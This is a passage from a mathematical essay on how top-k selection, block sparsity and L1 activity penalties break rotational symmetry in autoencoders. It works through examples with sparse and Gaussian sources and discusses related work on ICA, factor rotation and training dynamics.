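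### k in the role of λ

In an L1 penalty, λ sets how strongly the loss favours sparse hidden vectors, while top-k selection controls sparsity through k. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lists setting the number of active neurons directly, instead of tuning λ, as an advantage of top-k. Top-k also avoids the L1 penalty's tendency to shrink every positive activation.

When k = n, selection drops nothing and the full symmetry returns, as it does for the L1 penalty when λ = 0. The exact symmetries are the signed permutations for every k from 1 to n − 1, so they don't grow gradually as k approaches n.

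The largest loss a rotation can cause shrinks gradually as k grows. A vector along one axis loses nothing under top-k. If a rotation spreads it evenly over all n neurons, top-k drops a share 1 − k/n of its squared length. No vector can lose a larger share, since the k largest squares always make up at least k/n of the total. With 100 neurons, this share is 90% for k = 10 and 1% for k = 99.

### The top-1 error for two sparse sources

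We can calculate how much the rotation matters for the two-source data. Each source is nonzero with probability p and then equals ±1/√p. The encoder rotates the input by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees and keeps the activation with the larger magnitude. The decoder then rotates the result back.

Exactly one source is active with probability 2p(1 − p). The hidden vector then has squared length 1/p, and selection drops the part sin²θ/p. Both are active with probability p². The input then lies on a diagonal and has squared length 2/p, and after the rotation the smaller of its two squared coordinates is (1 − sin 2θ)/p. Multiplying by the probabilities and adding gives the expected squared error

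E(θ) = 2(1 − p) sin²θ + p(1 − sin 2θ).

At θ = 0, one end of the range, selection loses something only when both sources are active, so the error is p² · (1/p) = p. At 45 degrees, the other end, the squared length of a lone active source is split equally between the two neurons, and selection loses half of it. When both sources are active, their sum lies on one axis and selection loses nothing. The error is therefore 2p(1 − p) · 1/(2p) = 1 − p.

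For p = 0.1, the error is 0.1 on the axes and 0.9 at 45 degrees, out of a total variance of 2. The minimum isn't exactly on the axes, however. Rewriting the formula as

E(θ) = 1 − (1 − p) cos 2θ − p sin 2θ

shows that the minimum is 1 − √((1 − p)² + p²), at the angle where tan 2θ = p/(1 − p). For p = 0.1, this is an error of about 0.094 at 3.2 degrees. The loss gap between rotations is therefore about 0.81.

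| p | Error on the axes | Error at 45° | Best angle | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.3° | 0.00995 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2° | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5° | 0.293 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 41.8° | 0.094 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 45° | 0 |

The small tilt arises because both sources are sometimes active when selection can keep only one neuron. If the sources lie on the axes, the two activations are equal and half of the squared length is lost. Rotating by a small angle θ makes one activation larger than the other, which reduces this loss in proportion to θ. The rotation also adds loss when only one source is active, but only in proportion to θ², so the reduction is greater for small enough angles. Tilting by 3.2 degrees in the other direction works equally well.

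The axes give a lower error because the sources are sparse, not because of their covariance. If two independent Gaussian variables with the same covariance replaced the sources, selection still wouldn't commute with rotations, but the top-1 error would be 1 − 2/π, about 0.36, at every angle.

The loss gap of 0.81 also assumes that the decoder exactly undoes the encoder's rotation, as tied weights ensure. A separately trained decoder can remove most of the error. Just below 45 degrees, a source that is active alone still produces the larger activation in its own neuron, so the decoder can map that activation back to roughly the right source and scale it up. For p = 0.1, the best linear decoder reduces the error there from 0.9 to about 0.16. This decoder is within about 6 degrees of the sources, even though the encoder is almost 45 degrees away. When the weights are not tied, a poorly aligned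 encoder is therefore much weaker evidence that the network has failed to separate the sources.

### k-sparse autoencoders

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained networks very close to this example. Their encoder is linear, with weights tied to the decoder's, and only the k highest activations reach the decoder. Training backpropagates the error only through those k neurons. Makhzani and Frey call the selection the "only nonlinearity", because the rest of the computation is linear once the k neurons are chosen. Without the selection, the network would be an ordinary linear autoencoder, so the selection alone breaks the symmetry.

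"k-Sparse Autoencoders" proves when one round of selection finds the right neurons. Suppose the input is x = Wz, where z has k nonzero entries, all positive, and the columns of W have length 1. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. If kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest nonzero entry of z to the largest, the k largest entries of Wᵀx are in the same places as the nonzero entries of z. When the columns are perpendicular, μ is zero and Wᵀx equals z, so selection recovers z exactly. If the encoder instead uses columns mixed by a rotation O, they are still perpendicular, but it produces Oz, which usually has more than k nonzero entries. The encoder's weights therefore have to point along the original columns, not just be perpendicular to each other.

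On images of handwritten digits, neurons learned to respond to very local features with k = 100 and to longer strokes with k = 40. When k was small, a few neurons were selected for groups of images early in training, and the others never received an update. To avoid this, Makhzani and Frey started at k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. The network therefore depends less on the choice of coordinates at the start of training than it does later. Makhzani and Frey judged their networks by how well a classifier could use the features, and they did not compare rotations.

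### Sparsity over blocks

We can make the hidden layer sparse in blocks of neurons instead of individual neurons. If we apply the penalty or the selection to the length of each block's activation vector, rotations within a block change neither the penalty nor which blocks are selected.

The vector h = (3, 4, 0, 2) can be split into two blocks of neurons, (3, 4) and (0, 2), with lengths 5 and 2. Keeping the longer block gives (3, 4, 0, 0). A rotation inside the first block can turn (3, 4) into (5, 0). The block's length is still 5, so the selection still keeps it and the sum of the block lengths is still 7. The same rotation reduces the ordinary L1 norm from 9 to 7 and the squared error of ordinary top-1 selection from 13 to 4.

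When the blocks are of equal size, the remaining symmetries are rotations within each block and any reordering of whole blocks. Twelve neurons have 66 degrees of rotational freedom under an L2 penalty, 12 if they form four blocks of three, and none if every neuron is its own block.

The sum of block lengths is an old penalty in statistics. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed it as the group lasso, for regressions in which several variables together represent one factor, such as a category with many levels. A statistician can code such a factor in many equivalent ways that differ by a rotation. The choice of code can change which factors the regression selects under an L1 penalty, but not under the group lasso. Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann describe the group lasso penalty as lying between L1 and L2, since it selects whole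 groups but is unaffected by rotations within them.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the activations of vision models. Its block-sparse featurizers are sparse autoencoders that represent each feature by a small block of coordinates instead of one. Two of the three versions keep the k blocks with the largest norms. The third uses a group lasso penalty with the block soft thresholding described earlier. None applies a ReLU to single coordinates. A ReLU would restrict each block to part of its space, so the features could no longer rotate freely inside it.

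This freedom suits features that vary in more than one way. The possible orientations of a curve, for instance, form a circle. Top-1 selection by magnitude on two neurons cuts a circle into four arcs at the diagonals and loses about 18% of the squared length on average, while a block of two neurons can represent the whole circle. Earlier work on the vision model InceptionV1 had found separate neurons for different curve orientations, and Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers all of them.

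The drawback is that single coordinates inside a block have no stable meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore compute the principal directions of each block's output and interpret the feature along them, much as one recovers the principal directions from an autoencoder with an L2 penalty. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that control robots. During training, it ranks each block by its length times the overall size of its decoder weights, and rotating the coordinates inside the block changes neither. With blocks of size one, the length becomes an absolute value and the method reduces to top-k by magnitude.

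Fel and colleagues ran a test on artificial data, made by adding together points from known lines, circles and other shapes. A single block recovered an average of 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary top-k autoencoder. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently ran a similar test and found 77% against 36%. Both data sets consist of the kind of feature that blocks are designed for, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

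Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that training doesn't always reach the best arrangement. Some shapes were divided between two blocks, although every shape fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs. When they mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, the larger blocks tended to be longer, so selection favoured them. Dividing by the expected length favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. They calculated that the mixed design would have a lower loss than blocks of equal size if each feature settled in a block of the right size. But features settled in blocks during the first few passes through the data, and moving one later would have raised the loss for a long stretch of training before lowering it.

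## What an L1 activity penalty does in a purely linear network

A linear autoencoder has no ReLU or selection step, so its architecture treats all directions in the hidden space alike. An L1 activity penalty makes the loss depend on the neuron axes. But this affects the trained network only if something stops the network from shrinking its activations to almost nothing, and only if some rotations of the hidden code have a lower average L1 norm than others.

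### The rescaling loophole

With separate encoder and decoder weights, the penalised loss is

E‖x − W₂W₁x‖² + λE‖W₁x‖₁,

where E stands for the average over the data. Dividing W₁ by 100 and multiplying W₂ by 100 leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the penalty to a hundredth. The network can do this again and again, so the loss has no minimum. It can come as close as we like to the plain reconstruction error, and at any rotation. The difference in penalty between two rotations shrinks along with the activations, so the pull towards the cheaper one fades. A network that stops training early may still show a preference.

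The L2 weight penalty from the first section closes the loophole by penalising the large decoder weights that such rescaling requires. Tied weights close it too, because shrinking the encoder then also shrinks the decoder, which makes the reconstruction too small. Both remedies leave the hidden layer free to rotate, so neither favours a basis.

Fixing the length of every decoder column at 1 also closes the loophole, but this constraint can favour a basis by itself. Suppose the input has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and replace the L1 penalty with the squared L2 norm of h, which every rotation preserves. If the decoder is a rotation, its columns have length 1 and the squared norm averages 9 + 1 = 10. But the columns (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) also have length 1. The encoder that goes with them is

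h = (0.58x₁ + x₂, 0.58x₁ − x₂),

which still allows perfect reconstruction, and the squared norm now averages 4 + 4 = 8. No decoder with columns of length 1 does better, and the only others that do as well come from swapping the two columns or flipping their signs. Rotating this hidden layer by 45 degrees would give columns of lengths 1.22 and 0.71, which the constraint forbids.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that requiring activations to be non-negative can have a similar effect. It considers encoders that minimise a cross-entropy loss and have as many neurons as there are latent variables, the hidden quantities behind the data. Under this constraint, the encoder with the smallest average squared L2 norm has exactly one latent variable per neuron. Rotating the activations preserves their L2 norm but can make some of them negative.

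### Where the rotation enters the loss

The cleanest case has tied weights whose directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Let the columns of V be these directions before any rotation, and let z = Vᵀx be the corresponding code. After a rotation O, the network encodes x as Oz and reconstructs it as VOᵀOz = Vz. The loss is therefore

E‖x − Vz‖² + λE‖Oz‖₁,

and only the second term depends on O. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, find that an L1 penalty also makes the weight columns somewhat shorter than 1, so the formula is exact only in the limit of small λ.

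Which rotation is cheapest now depends entirely on how z is distributed.

### Gaussian data

If the coordinates of z are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so are the coordinates of Oz. Each has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the average penalty for two neurons is about 1.60λ at every rotation. Rotating the code changes the L1 norm of individual data points, but the increases and decreases cancel on average. The penalty therefore doesn't favor any rotation, however large λ is.

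Unequal variances change this. Let σⱼ² be the variance of the data along principal direction j. After a rotation O, neuron i has variance

vᵢ = Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ² σⱼ²,

and the penalty is λ√(2/π) times the sum of the standard deviations √vᵢ. The squares Oᵢⱼ² add up to 1 along each row and each column of O, so each vᵢ is a weighted average of the original variances, and the total variance stays the same. In other words, the original variances majorize the new ones: the m largest of the original variances add up to at least as much as the m largest of the new ones, for every m. Rotation can only even the variances out.

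Evening them out raises the penalty, because the square root is a concave function. The square root of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the square roots:

√vᵢ ≥ Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ² σⱼ.

Summing this over the neurons gives Σᵢ√vᵢ ≥ Σⱼσⱼ, because each column of squares sums to 1. The right-hand side is the value when the neurons align with the principal axes, so no rotation gives a lower penalty. Equality holds only if each neuron mixes directions of equal variance. If all the variances differ, each neuron must therefore align with a different principal direction, in any order and with either sign.

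For variances 9 and 1, the penalty on the principal axes is 0.798 · (3 + 1) = 3.19, in units of λ. At 45 degrees both neurons have variance 5, and the penalty is 0.798 · 2√5 = 3.57, about 12% more. An L1 activity penalty can therefore line up single neurons with the principal directions, which the L2 weight penalty in Kunin and colleagues' autoencoder could not do. The resulting code isn't sparse, because a Gaussian activation is almost never exactly zero. So a privileged basis can show up in a network's weights even when every neuron is active on almost every input.

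This result depends on the decoder's columns being perpendicular. If they only need to have length 1, the columns (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) from the earlier example give two neurons with variance 4, and the penalty is again 0.798 · (2 + 2) = 3.19. Multiplying the first row of any rotation matrix by √3 and then rescaling its columns to length 1 gives a decoder with the same penalty as the principal axes.

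None of these decoders has a lower L1 penalty than the principal axes. Let S be the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, 3 and 1, let dⱼ be the decoder's columns, and let rⱼ be the encoder's rows. With perfect reconstruction, the terms dⱼᵀSrⱼ add up to the trace of S, which is 4. Each term is at most ‖dⱼ‖‖Srⱼ‖, which is the standard deviation of neuron j because dⱼ has unit length, so the standard deviations add up to at least 4. The L1 penalty therefore picks out a basis for this data when the decoder's columns are perpendicular, but not when only their lengths are fixed. The squared L2 norm picks out a basis only in the second case.

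### Two sparse sources

The two sources in the first section's data have equal variances, so only the shape of their distribution can give one rotation a lower L1 penalty than another. Each source equals ±1/√p with probability p and is zero otherwise. We rotate the code by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees.

With probability 2p(1 − p), exactly one source is active, and the L1 norm is (cos θ + sin θ)/√p. With probability p², both are active. One neuron then has absolute activation (cos θ + sin θ)/√p and the other (cos θ − sin θ)/√p, which add up to 2 cos θ/√p. The average L1 norm is therefore

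2√p [cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ].

For p = 0.1, this is 0.632 on the axes. It rises to 0.851 at about 42 degrees, where tan θ = 1 − p, then falls to 0.850 at 45 degrees. The curve is symmetric about 45 degrees, so that angle is a shallow local minimum. The loss differs by up to about 0.22λ between rotations.

The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at its minimum on the axes. It rises by about 0.57 per radian as soon as the code turns either way, so the best angle is exactly zero. The top-1 error for the same data had its minimum 3.2 degrees off the axes, because the error from a lone source grew only with the square of the angle. The L1 penalty on a lone source grows in proportion to the angle, and the draws with two active sources can't outweigh that increase.

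The local minimum at 45 degrees is shallow, but it can trap a network. If training follows the slope of this curve, any starting angle between about 42 and 48 degrees leads to 45 degrees, where both neurons respond equally to both sources. This range covers 6 of every 90 degrees, or about one random start in 15. For p = 0.5, the share of starts that end at 45 degrees is 41%, even though the axes still have the lowest penalty.

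### When dense sources make mixtures cheaper

The bracket in the formula equals 1 on the axes and (2 − p)/√2 at 45 degrees. The value at 45 degrees is smaller when the density p exceeds 2 − √2, about 0.59, and the L1 penalty then favours neurons that read mixtures of the sources.

At p = 1, the penalty favors the 45-degree rotation because it cuts the L1 norm of every draw from 2 to 1.41. After the rotation, one neuron is active when the two sources have the same sign, and the other is active when they have opposite signs. This code is sparser, but its neurons no longer correspond to the quantities that generated the data.

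The L1 norm is also an imperfect measure of sparsity. For p = 0.6, it is slightly lower at 45 degrees than on the axes (1.534 against 1.549), but more neurons are active on average (1.32 against 1.2). The 45-degree code has fewer active neurons on average only when p is above 2/3.

Density alone doesn't produce this reversal, however. Suppose an active source has a Gaussian value with variance 1/p instead of the value ±1/√p. When both sources are active, their joint distribution is round and the angle makes no difference. When only one is active, turning away from the axes always raises the L1 norm. The average is

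2√(2p/π) [(1 − p)(cos θ + sin θ) + p],

which is lowest on the axes for every p below 1. The table gives both averages, in units of λ.

| p | ±1/√p sources, on the axes | ±1/√p sources, at 45° | Gaussian-valued sources, on the axes | Gaussian-valued sources, at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.281 | 0.160 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.850 | 0.505 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.500 | 1.128 | 1.362 |
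| 0.6 | 1.549 | 1.534 | 1.236 | 1.441 |
| 0.9 | 1.897 | 1.476 | 1.514 | 1.577 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.414 | 1.596 | 1.596 |

*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) studies the same cost in any number of dimensions. The decoder is a square, invertible matrix with columns of length 1, and the cost is the average L1 norm of the code that reconstructs the data exactly. A local minimum is called sharp if the cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as it does on the axes above. The true decoder is a sharp local minimum if the true directions are perpendicular and the sources are independent, average to zero and are sometimes inactive.

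Under the further condition that active sources almost never cancel exactly in a weighted sum, they prove that it is the only one, apart from reorderings and sign flips. Gaussian-valued sources meet this condition, and for them 45 degrees is a smooth maximum. Wang and colleagues point out that sources with only two possible nonzero values don't meet it, because s₁ − s₂ can be zero when both are active. These cancellations create the second corner at 45 degrees.

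The true decoder can be the only sharp local minimum without having the lowest expected L1 norm. In a counterexample from Wang and colleagues, two sources are each active with probability 0.67, and their values are drawn from two long, thin Gaussian clouds along the diagonals. The expected L1 norm is about 10.74 on the true axes and 10.59 at 45 degrees. Running the optimisation several times and keeping the lowest loss, which Wang and colleagues describe as common practice, would therefore miss the true axes. A test for sharpness would still identify them, and the paper proposes one based on small perturbations of the decoder.

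The true directions don't have to be perpendicular either, if only the column lengths are fixed. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning*, worked out when the true decoder is a local minimum for Gaussian-valued sources. Suppose there are K directions, each pair has inner product μ, and s randomly chosen sources are active at a time. In the later paper's version, the true decoder is a sharp local minimum exactly when

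μ√s < (K − s)/(K − 1).

With 100 directions and μ = 0.1, this allows up to 38 active sources. The L1 penalty can therefore recover fairly dense codes, at least if training starts close enough to the right answer.

### Reconstruction ICA

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear map whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. A common version first whitens the data, transforming them linearly so that their covariance is the identity matrix. It then looks for perpendicular unit directions that minimise a smoothed L1 norm of the outputs. Whitening removes the differences in variance that gave the principal axes the lowest L1 penalty for Gaussian data, so only the shape of the distribution determines the rotation. It also makes the directions of independent sources perpendicular, even if they weren't before.

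Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the requirement of perpendicular unit directions with a reconstruction error. Their method, Reconstruction ICA, minimises a weighted sum of

‖WᵀWx − x‖² and Σⱼ log cosh(wⱼ · x),

averaged over the data, where wⱼ is row j of W. This is exactly a linear autoencoder with tied weights and a smoothed L1 activity penalty.

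Two lemmas connect it to ordinary ICA. The first applies to whitened data, where the covariance of x is I. The reconstruction error is the squared length of (WᵀW − I)x, and its average over whitened data is ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Good reconstruction therefore requires WᵀW to be close to the identity.

The second lemma is that ‖WᵀW − I‖² and ‖WWᵀ − I‖² differ only by a constant. Expanding the squares gives tr(WᵀWWᵀW) − 2tr(WᵀW) in both cases, plus the number of inputs in the first and the number of neurons in the second. Minimising the reconstruction error therefore also brings the rows of W as close as possible to perpendicular unit vectors. If there are no more neurons than inputs, and the weight on the reconstruction error grows without limit, the rows become exactly perpendicular and the problem becomes ordinary ICA. Le and colleagues put the adjustable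 weight on the reconstruction error, so their limit corresponds to λ approaching zero here.

The equivalence holds for the kind of ICA that suits sparse sources. Kanavati and colleagues describe a more general kind, which looks for outputs that differ from a Gaussian in either direction. The two kinds give different results for data spread evenly over a square. With variance 1 in each coordinate, the average L1 norm is 1.73 when the neurons align with the sides and 1.63 when they align with the diagonals, so an L1 penalty turns them towards the diagonals. General ICA would recover the sides, because the coordinates along them are independent.

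Le and colleagues tried both methods on 20,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from natural images. Ordinary ICA learned noisy filters from both raw and approximately whitened patches. Reconstruction ICA learned structured filters from both, and its activations had higher kurtosis. When the data are white and the layer is no wider than the input, the reconstruction error alone can't explain that structure, because the error is the same at every rotation and nearly all rotations give filters that look like noise.

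Reconstruction ICA also allows more neurons than inputs. Ordinary ICA does not, because it requires the neurons' weight vectors to be mutually perpendicular, and a plane, for example, has no three such directions. Three neurons whose weight vectors point 120 degrees apart, each with length 0.82, reconstruct every point in a plane perfectly. Le and colleagues trained layers up to six times as wide as the input. Training the widest took about an hour, compared with two days for an earlier method of ICA with extra neurons. At four times the input's width, the filters covered a broad range of frequencies and orientations.

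In a wide linear layer, though, the L1 penalty may work against the desired code. Suppose three sources of size 1 point along those three directions, and only one is active at a time. The three-neuron network responds with activations of 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41, whose L1 norm is 1.63. If the network instead turns off one neuron and makes the other two perpendicular, with one aligned with a source, the average L1 norm is only 1.24. Le and colleagues mention that some rows of W may shrink to zero in wide layers, and they constrain the row lengths to prevent this. A ReLU would also help in this example because it would remove the two negative responses.

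### Rotating a solution after fitting it

Instead of adding a penalty during training, one can fit the model first and then choose the rotation that makes it sparsest. Factor analysis has long used this approach. It explains many observed variables, such as answers on a personality test, by a few hidden factors. The factors correspond to hidden activations, and numbers called loadings correspond to the decoder's weights, so the fit has the same rotational freedom. In the 1940s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued for choosing a rotation that makes most loadings zero, so that each factor affects only a few variables.

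Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, choose the rotation that minimises the sum of |loading|ᵖ, for some p between 0 and 1. With p = 1, the sum is the L1 norm of the decoder's weights. They prove that if each observed variable depends on at most one factor, the true loadings are the only minimum, up to the order and signs of the factors.

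Sparse loadings can determine the axes even when an activity penalty can't. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 each drive a separate pair of observed variables, with loadings of 1. The L1 norm of the loadings is 4 on the true axes and 5.66 after a 45-degree rotation, while the average L1 norm of the activations is 1.60 at every angle. Sparse loadings work because the observed variables have fixed axes, like the input features in Ng's theorem. *DSReg* (2026), which uses sparse dependencies to resolve an unknown rotation of a model's latent variables, traces this use of sparsity in place of non-Gaussian sources back to 2009.

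The L1 norm doesn't always find the sparsest loadings. Liu and colleagues give an example with seven variables and two factors in which p = 0.5 recovers the true loadings and p = 1 does not. L1 fails here because their method lets the factors become correlated. A small rotation that kept the factors uncorrelated would raise the L1 norm, since it would make four zero loadings nonzero. But tilting one factor towards the other makes only two zero loadings nonzero, which adds 1.31 to the L1 norm per radian of tilt, and shrinks three other loadings, which subtracts 1.55 per radian. Liu and colleagues still recommend starting with p = 1, because smaller values make the optimisation harder and usually gave similar results in their simulations and real data.

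*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that L1 rotation can miss the true loadings when many variables depend on two factors at once, again by letting the factors become correlated. Smooth criteria have a more general problem. Varimax, the best-known rotation method, rewards large fourth powers of the loadings. Like the L4 penalty, it has zero slope at zero, so the nonzero loadings can pull the rotation slightly away from the true one. More data won't remove this error if the true loadings cause it. To avoid it, Cui and colleagues use a penalty that has a corner at zero, like the L1 norm, but levels off for large values.

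They also point out that the loadings and the activations can swap roles. Rotating a fitted model to make its activations sparse is a form of sparse ICA. With an L1 criterion and a decoder whose columns stay perpendicular, this method minimises the same E‖Oz‖₁ as the activity penalty. Correlated factors correspond to decoder columns that aren't perpendicular, and tied orthonormal weights rule out such columns.

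One can also apply such a rotation to other trained networks. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) considers representations that different training runs reproduce only up to an invertible linear map. Whitening reduces this ambiguity to a rotation, and ICA then reduces it to reordering and sign flips. The network's own neurons need not have been aligned with the axes that ICA finds.

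Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model trained with an L1 penalty on its loadings approaches the rotated solution as the weight of the penalty goes to zero. The same reasoning applies to activations in a network with tied weights. When the penalty weight λ is tiny, minimizing the loss allows almost no increase in reconstruction error, but the penalty can still select among the rotations that leave the error unchanged. Any positive λ therefore determines the best rotation if the penalty on the data varies with rotation, though the differences in loss may be too small for training to find that rotation.

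## How the preference grows with the penalty weight

The strength of an L1 penalty's preference for the neuron axes can mean several things: how much symmetry remains, how much the loss differs between rotations, how fast training turns the code towards the rotation with the lowest loss, or how far noise pushes it away. Each depends differently on the penalty weight λ. The exact symmetry changes abruptly, because every rotation leaves the loss of a linear autoencoder unchanged whatever the data when λ = 0, but only the signed permutations do at any λ above zero, however small.

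### The loss gap at small λ

With tied weights and good reconstruction, only the term λE‖Oz‖₁ depends on the rotation O. The loss gap between rotations is therefore λ times a number that depends only on the data. For the two sparse sources with p = 0.1, the gap is about 0.22λ. At λ = 0.01 that is 0.0022, against a total variance of 2, so it would be hard to tell from the training loss whether the code had aligned with the axes.

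Halving λ halves the differences between rotations without changing their order. As λ tends to zero, the preferred rotation is still the one with the lowest E‖Oz‖₁. If E‖Oz‖₁ is the same for every rotation, no λ can create a preference. Gaussian data with equal variances are one example, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove the same for their ring of ReLU neurons when the inputs are spread evenly over the circle.

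The gap can shrink as sources become sparser. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.081λ, because a source with variance 1 has a smaller average absolute value when it is active less often, which reduces the whole penalty. But as a share of the penalty on the axes, the gap rises from 35% to 41%.

### How long it takes to align

Gradient descent changes the weights and not the angle θ directly. Turning two neurons with tied weights by a small angle dθ moves their four weights a distance of √2 dθ, and this halves the speed at which the angle follows the slope of the loss. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then for small λ

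dθ/dt = −(λ/2) · (slope of the average L1 norm at θ).

Since λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, halving λ makes the code follow the same path at half the speed, so the time to align is proportional to 1/λ.

For p = 0.1, a code that starts 20 degrees from the axes reaches them at t ≈ 1.6/λ. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, that takes 16,000 steps. Reconstruction corrects the overall scale of the weights much faster. If they are slightly too small or too large, the mismatch shrinks like e^(−8t) and falls to 1% of its initial size in fewer than 60 steps.

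Bamler and Mandt (2018), in *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, describe this as a general problem. A loss with rotational symmetry has a ring of equally good minima, and a small L1 regulariser turns the ring into a shallow valley with one preferred point. Gradient descent reaches the valley quickly but then moves slowly along it, which they attribute to the low curvature in that direction. That explanation suits smooth penalties, but the curvature isn't defined at a corner, and gradient descent approaches the minimum differently there.

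With sparse sources, the minimum is a corner. The slope for p = 0.1 stays near 0.57 up to the axes, so the code turns at a nearly constant speed and reaches them in a finite time. A sliding object slowed only by dry friction also stops in a finite time. *Brownian motion with dry friction* (Touchette, Van der Straeten and Just, 2010) gives this time as v₀/Δ for an object with initial speed v₀ and constant deceleration Δ. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, however, overshoots the corner and jumps back and forth across it by angles of at most about 0.28λη.

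With Gaussian data, the minimum is smooth. For variances 9 and 1, the average L1 norm near the principal axes is 3.19 + 2.13θ², so

dθ/dt = −2.13λθ.

The pull weakens as the code gets closer to alignment, and the angle decays exponentially without ever reaching zero. Each tenfold reduction in the angle takes another 1.08/λ units of time. The total time is still proportional to 1/λ, but it now also depends on how accurate the alignment has to be.

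Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018) prove in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* that gradient descent can reach the corner in higher dimensions. They minimise the average absolute value of the data's coordinate along a unit direction, for independent sources that are usually zero and otherwise Gaussian. With unlimited data, the only minima are the source axes. Directions that weight several sources equally are also stationary, but this average falls in some direction from each of them, so they aren't minima, unlike the 45-degree direction for ±1/√p sources. With probability at least one half, a random start lands in a region from which descent finds an axis, and repeated runs find all the axes.

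Their lower bound on the pull towards the nearest axis is proportional to p(1 − p), so it vanishes for sources that are always active. It also falls as the number of dimensions n grows. Their objective has no reconstruction term, and the method rescales the direction to length 1 after every step, so λ never appears. The proof shows that a corner is reachable from a random start, but it doesn't show how fast an autoencoder with a small λ would get there.

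### How far noise tilts the code

Training usually estimates the gradient from small random batches of data, so the weights keep jittering after they reach a minimum. A simple model, borrowed from physics, gives each setting w of the weights a long-run probability density proportional to

exp(−L(w)/T),

where L is the loss and T is a temperature that measures the noise. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*…, derive this form for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all relevant directions, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. The temperature is then proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as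 Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a similar long-run distribution, which depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

At a corner, the loss rises by λs|θ|, where s is the slope of the average L1 norm. The density is then proportional to exp(−λs|θ|/T), and the average tilt is

T/(λs).

At a smooth minimum, the loss rises by ½λcθ², where c is the curvature of the average L1 norm. The tilt then has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation

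√(T/(λc)).

The table shows both formulas evaluated at T = 0.0001, using the two sparse sources for the corner (s = 0.57) and the Gaussian data for the smooth minimum (c = 4.26).

| λ | Time to turn 20° to a corner, without noise | Average tilt at the corner | Average tilt at the smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.1° | 0.7° |
| 0.01 | 160 | 1° | 2.2° |
| 0.001 | 1,600 | 10° | 7° |

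When λ is large, the code stays closer to a corner than to a smooth minimum, but this difference disappears as λ falls. Each tenfold cut in λ multiplies the tilt by 10 at the corner and by about 3.2 at the smooth minimum. For the sparse sources, the loss gap of 0.22λ equals T at λ ≈ 0.0005. Well below that value, the code is almost equally likely to be at any angle.

Noise also affects how long old tilts persist. In the model of Touchette and colleagues, the correlation time at a corner is proportional to the noise strength divided by the square of the pull, so at fixed noise it grows as 1/λ² when λ shrinks. At a smooth minimum it grows only as 1/λ.

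These formulas assume that T doesn't depend on λ, which is reasonable for random noise added to the weights but not for batch noise in a tied linear autoencoder. There, the reconstruction error of each data point is the same at every rotation, so its gradient has no component along a rotation. To first order in the learning rate, only the penalty's gradient can jitter the angle, and this gradient is proportional to λ. The effective temperature for rotations is therefore proportional to λ², which makes the tilt proportional to λ at a corner and to √λ at a smooth minimum. A weak penalty then aligns the code more slowly than a strong one but, given enough time, more accurately.

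*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a broad class of continuous symmetries, gradient noise moves the weights systematically along the flat directions of the loss, towards a point that doesn't depend on where training started. Where such a drift exists, a weak penalty competes with it.

### When λ is large

The gap can't keep growing in proportion to λ, because the network can lower the penalty by shrinking its activations. Suppose the tied weights are a rotation multiplied by an amplitude a. The network then reconstructs x as a²x. With the two sources on the axes, each coordinate costs

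(1 − a²)² + λa√p.

For small λ, the best amplitude is about 1 − λ√p/8. As λ grows, the code shrinks further, and eventually it is cheaper to turn it off. At a = 0, each coordinate costs exactly 1, the variance the network fails to reconstruct. A nonzero code costs less only if

λ√p < 2a − a³.

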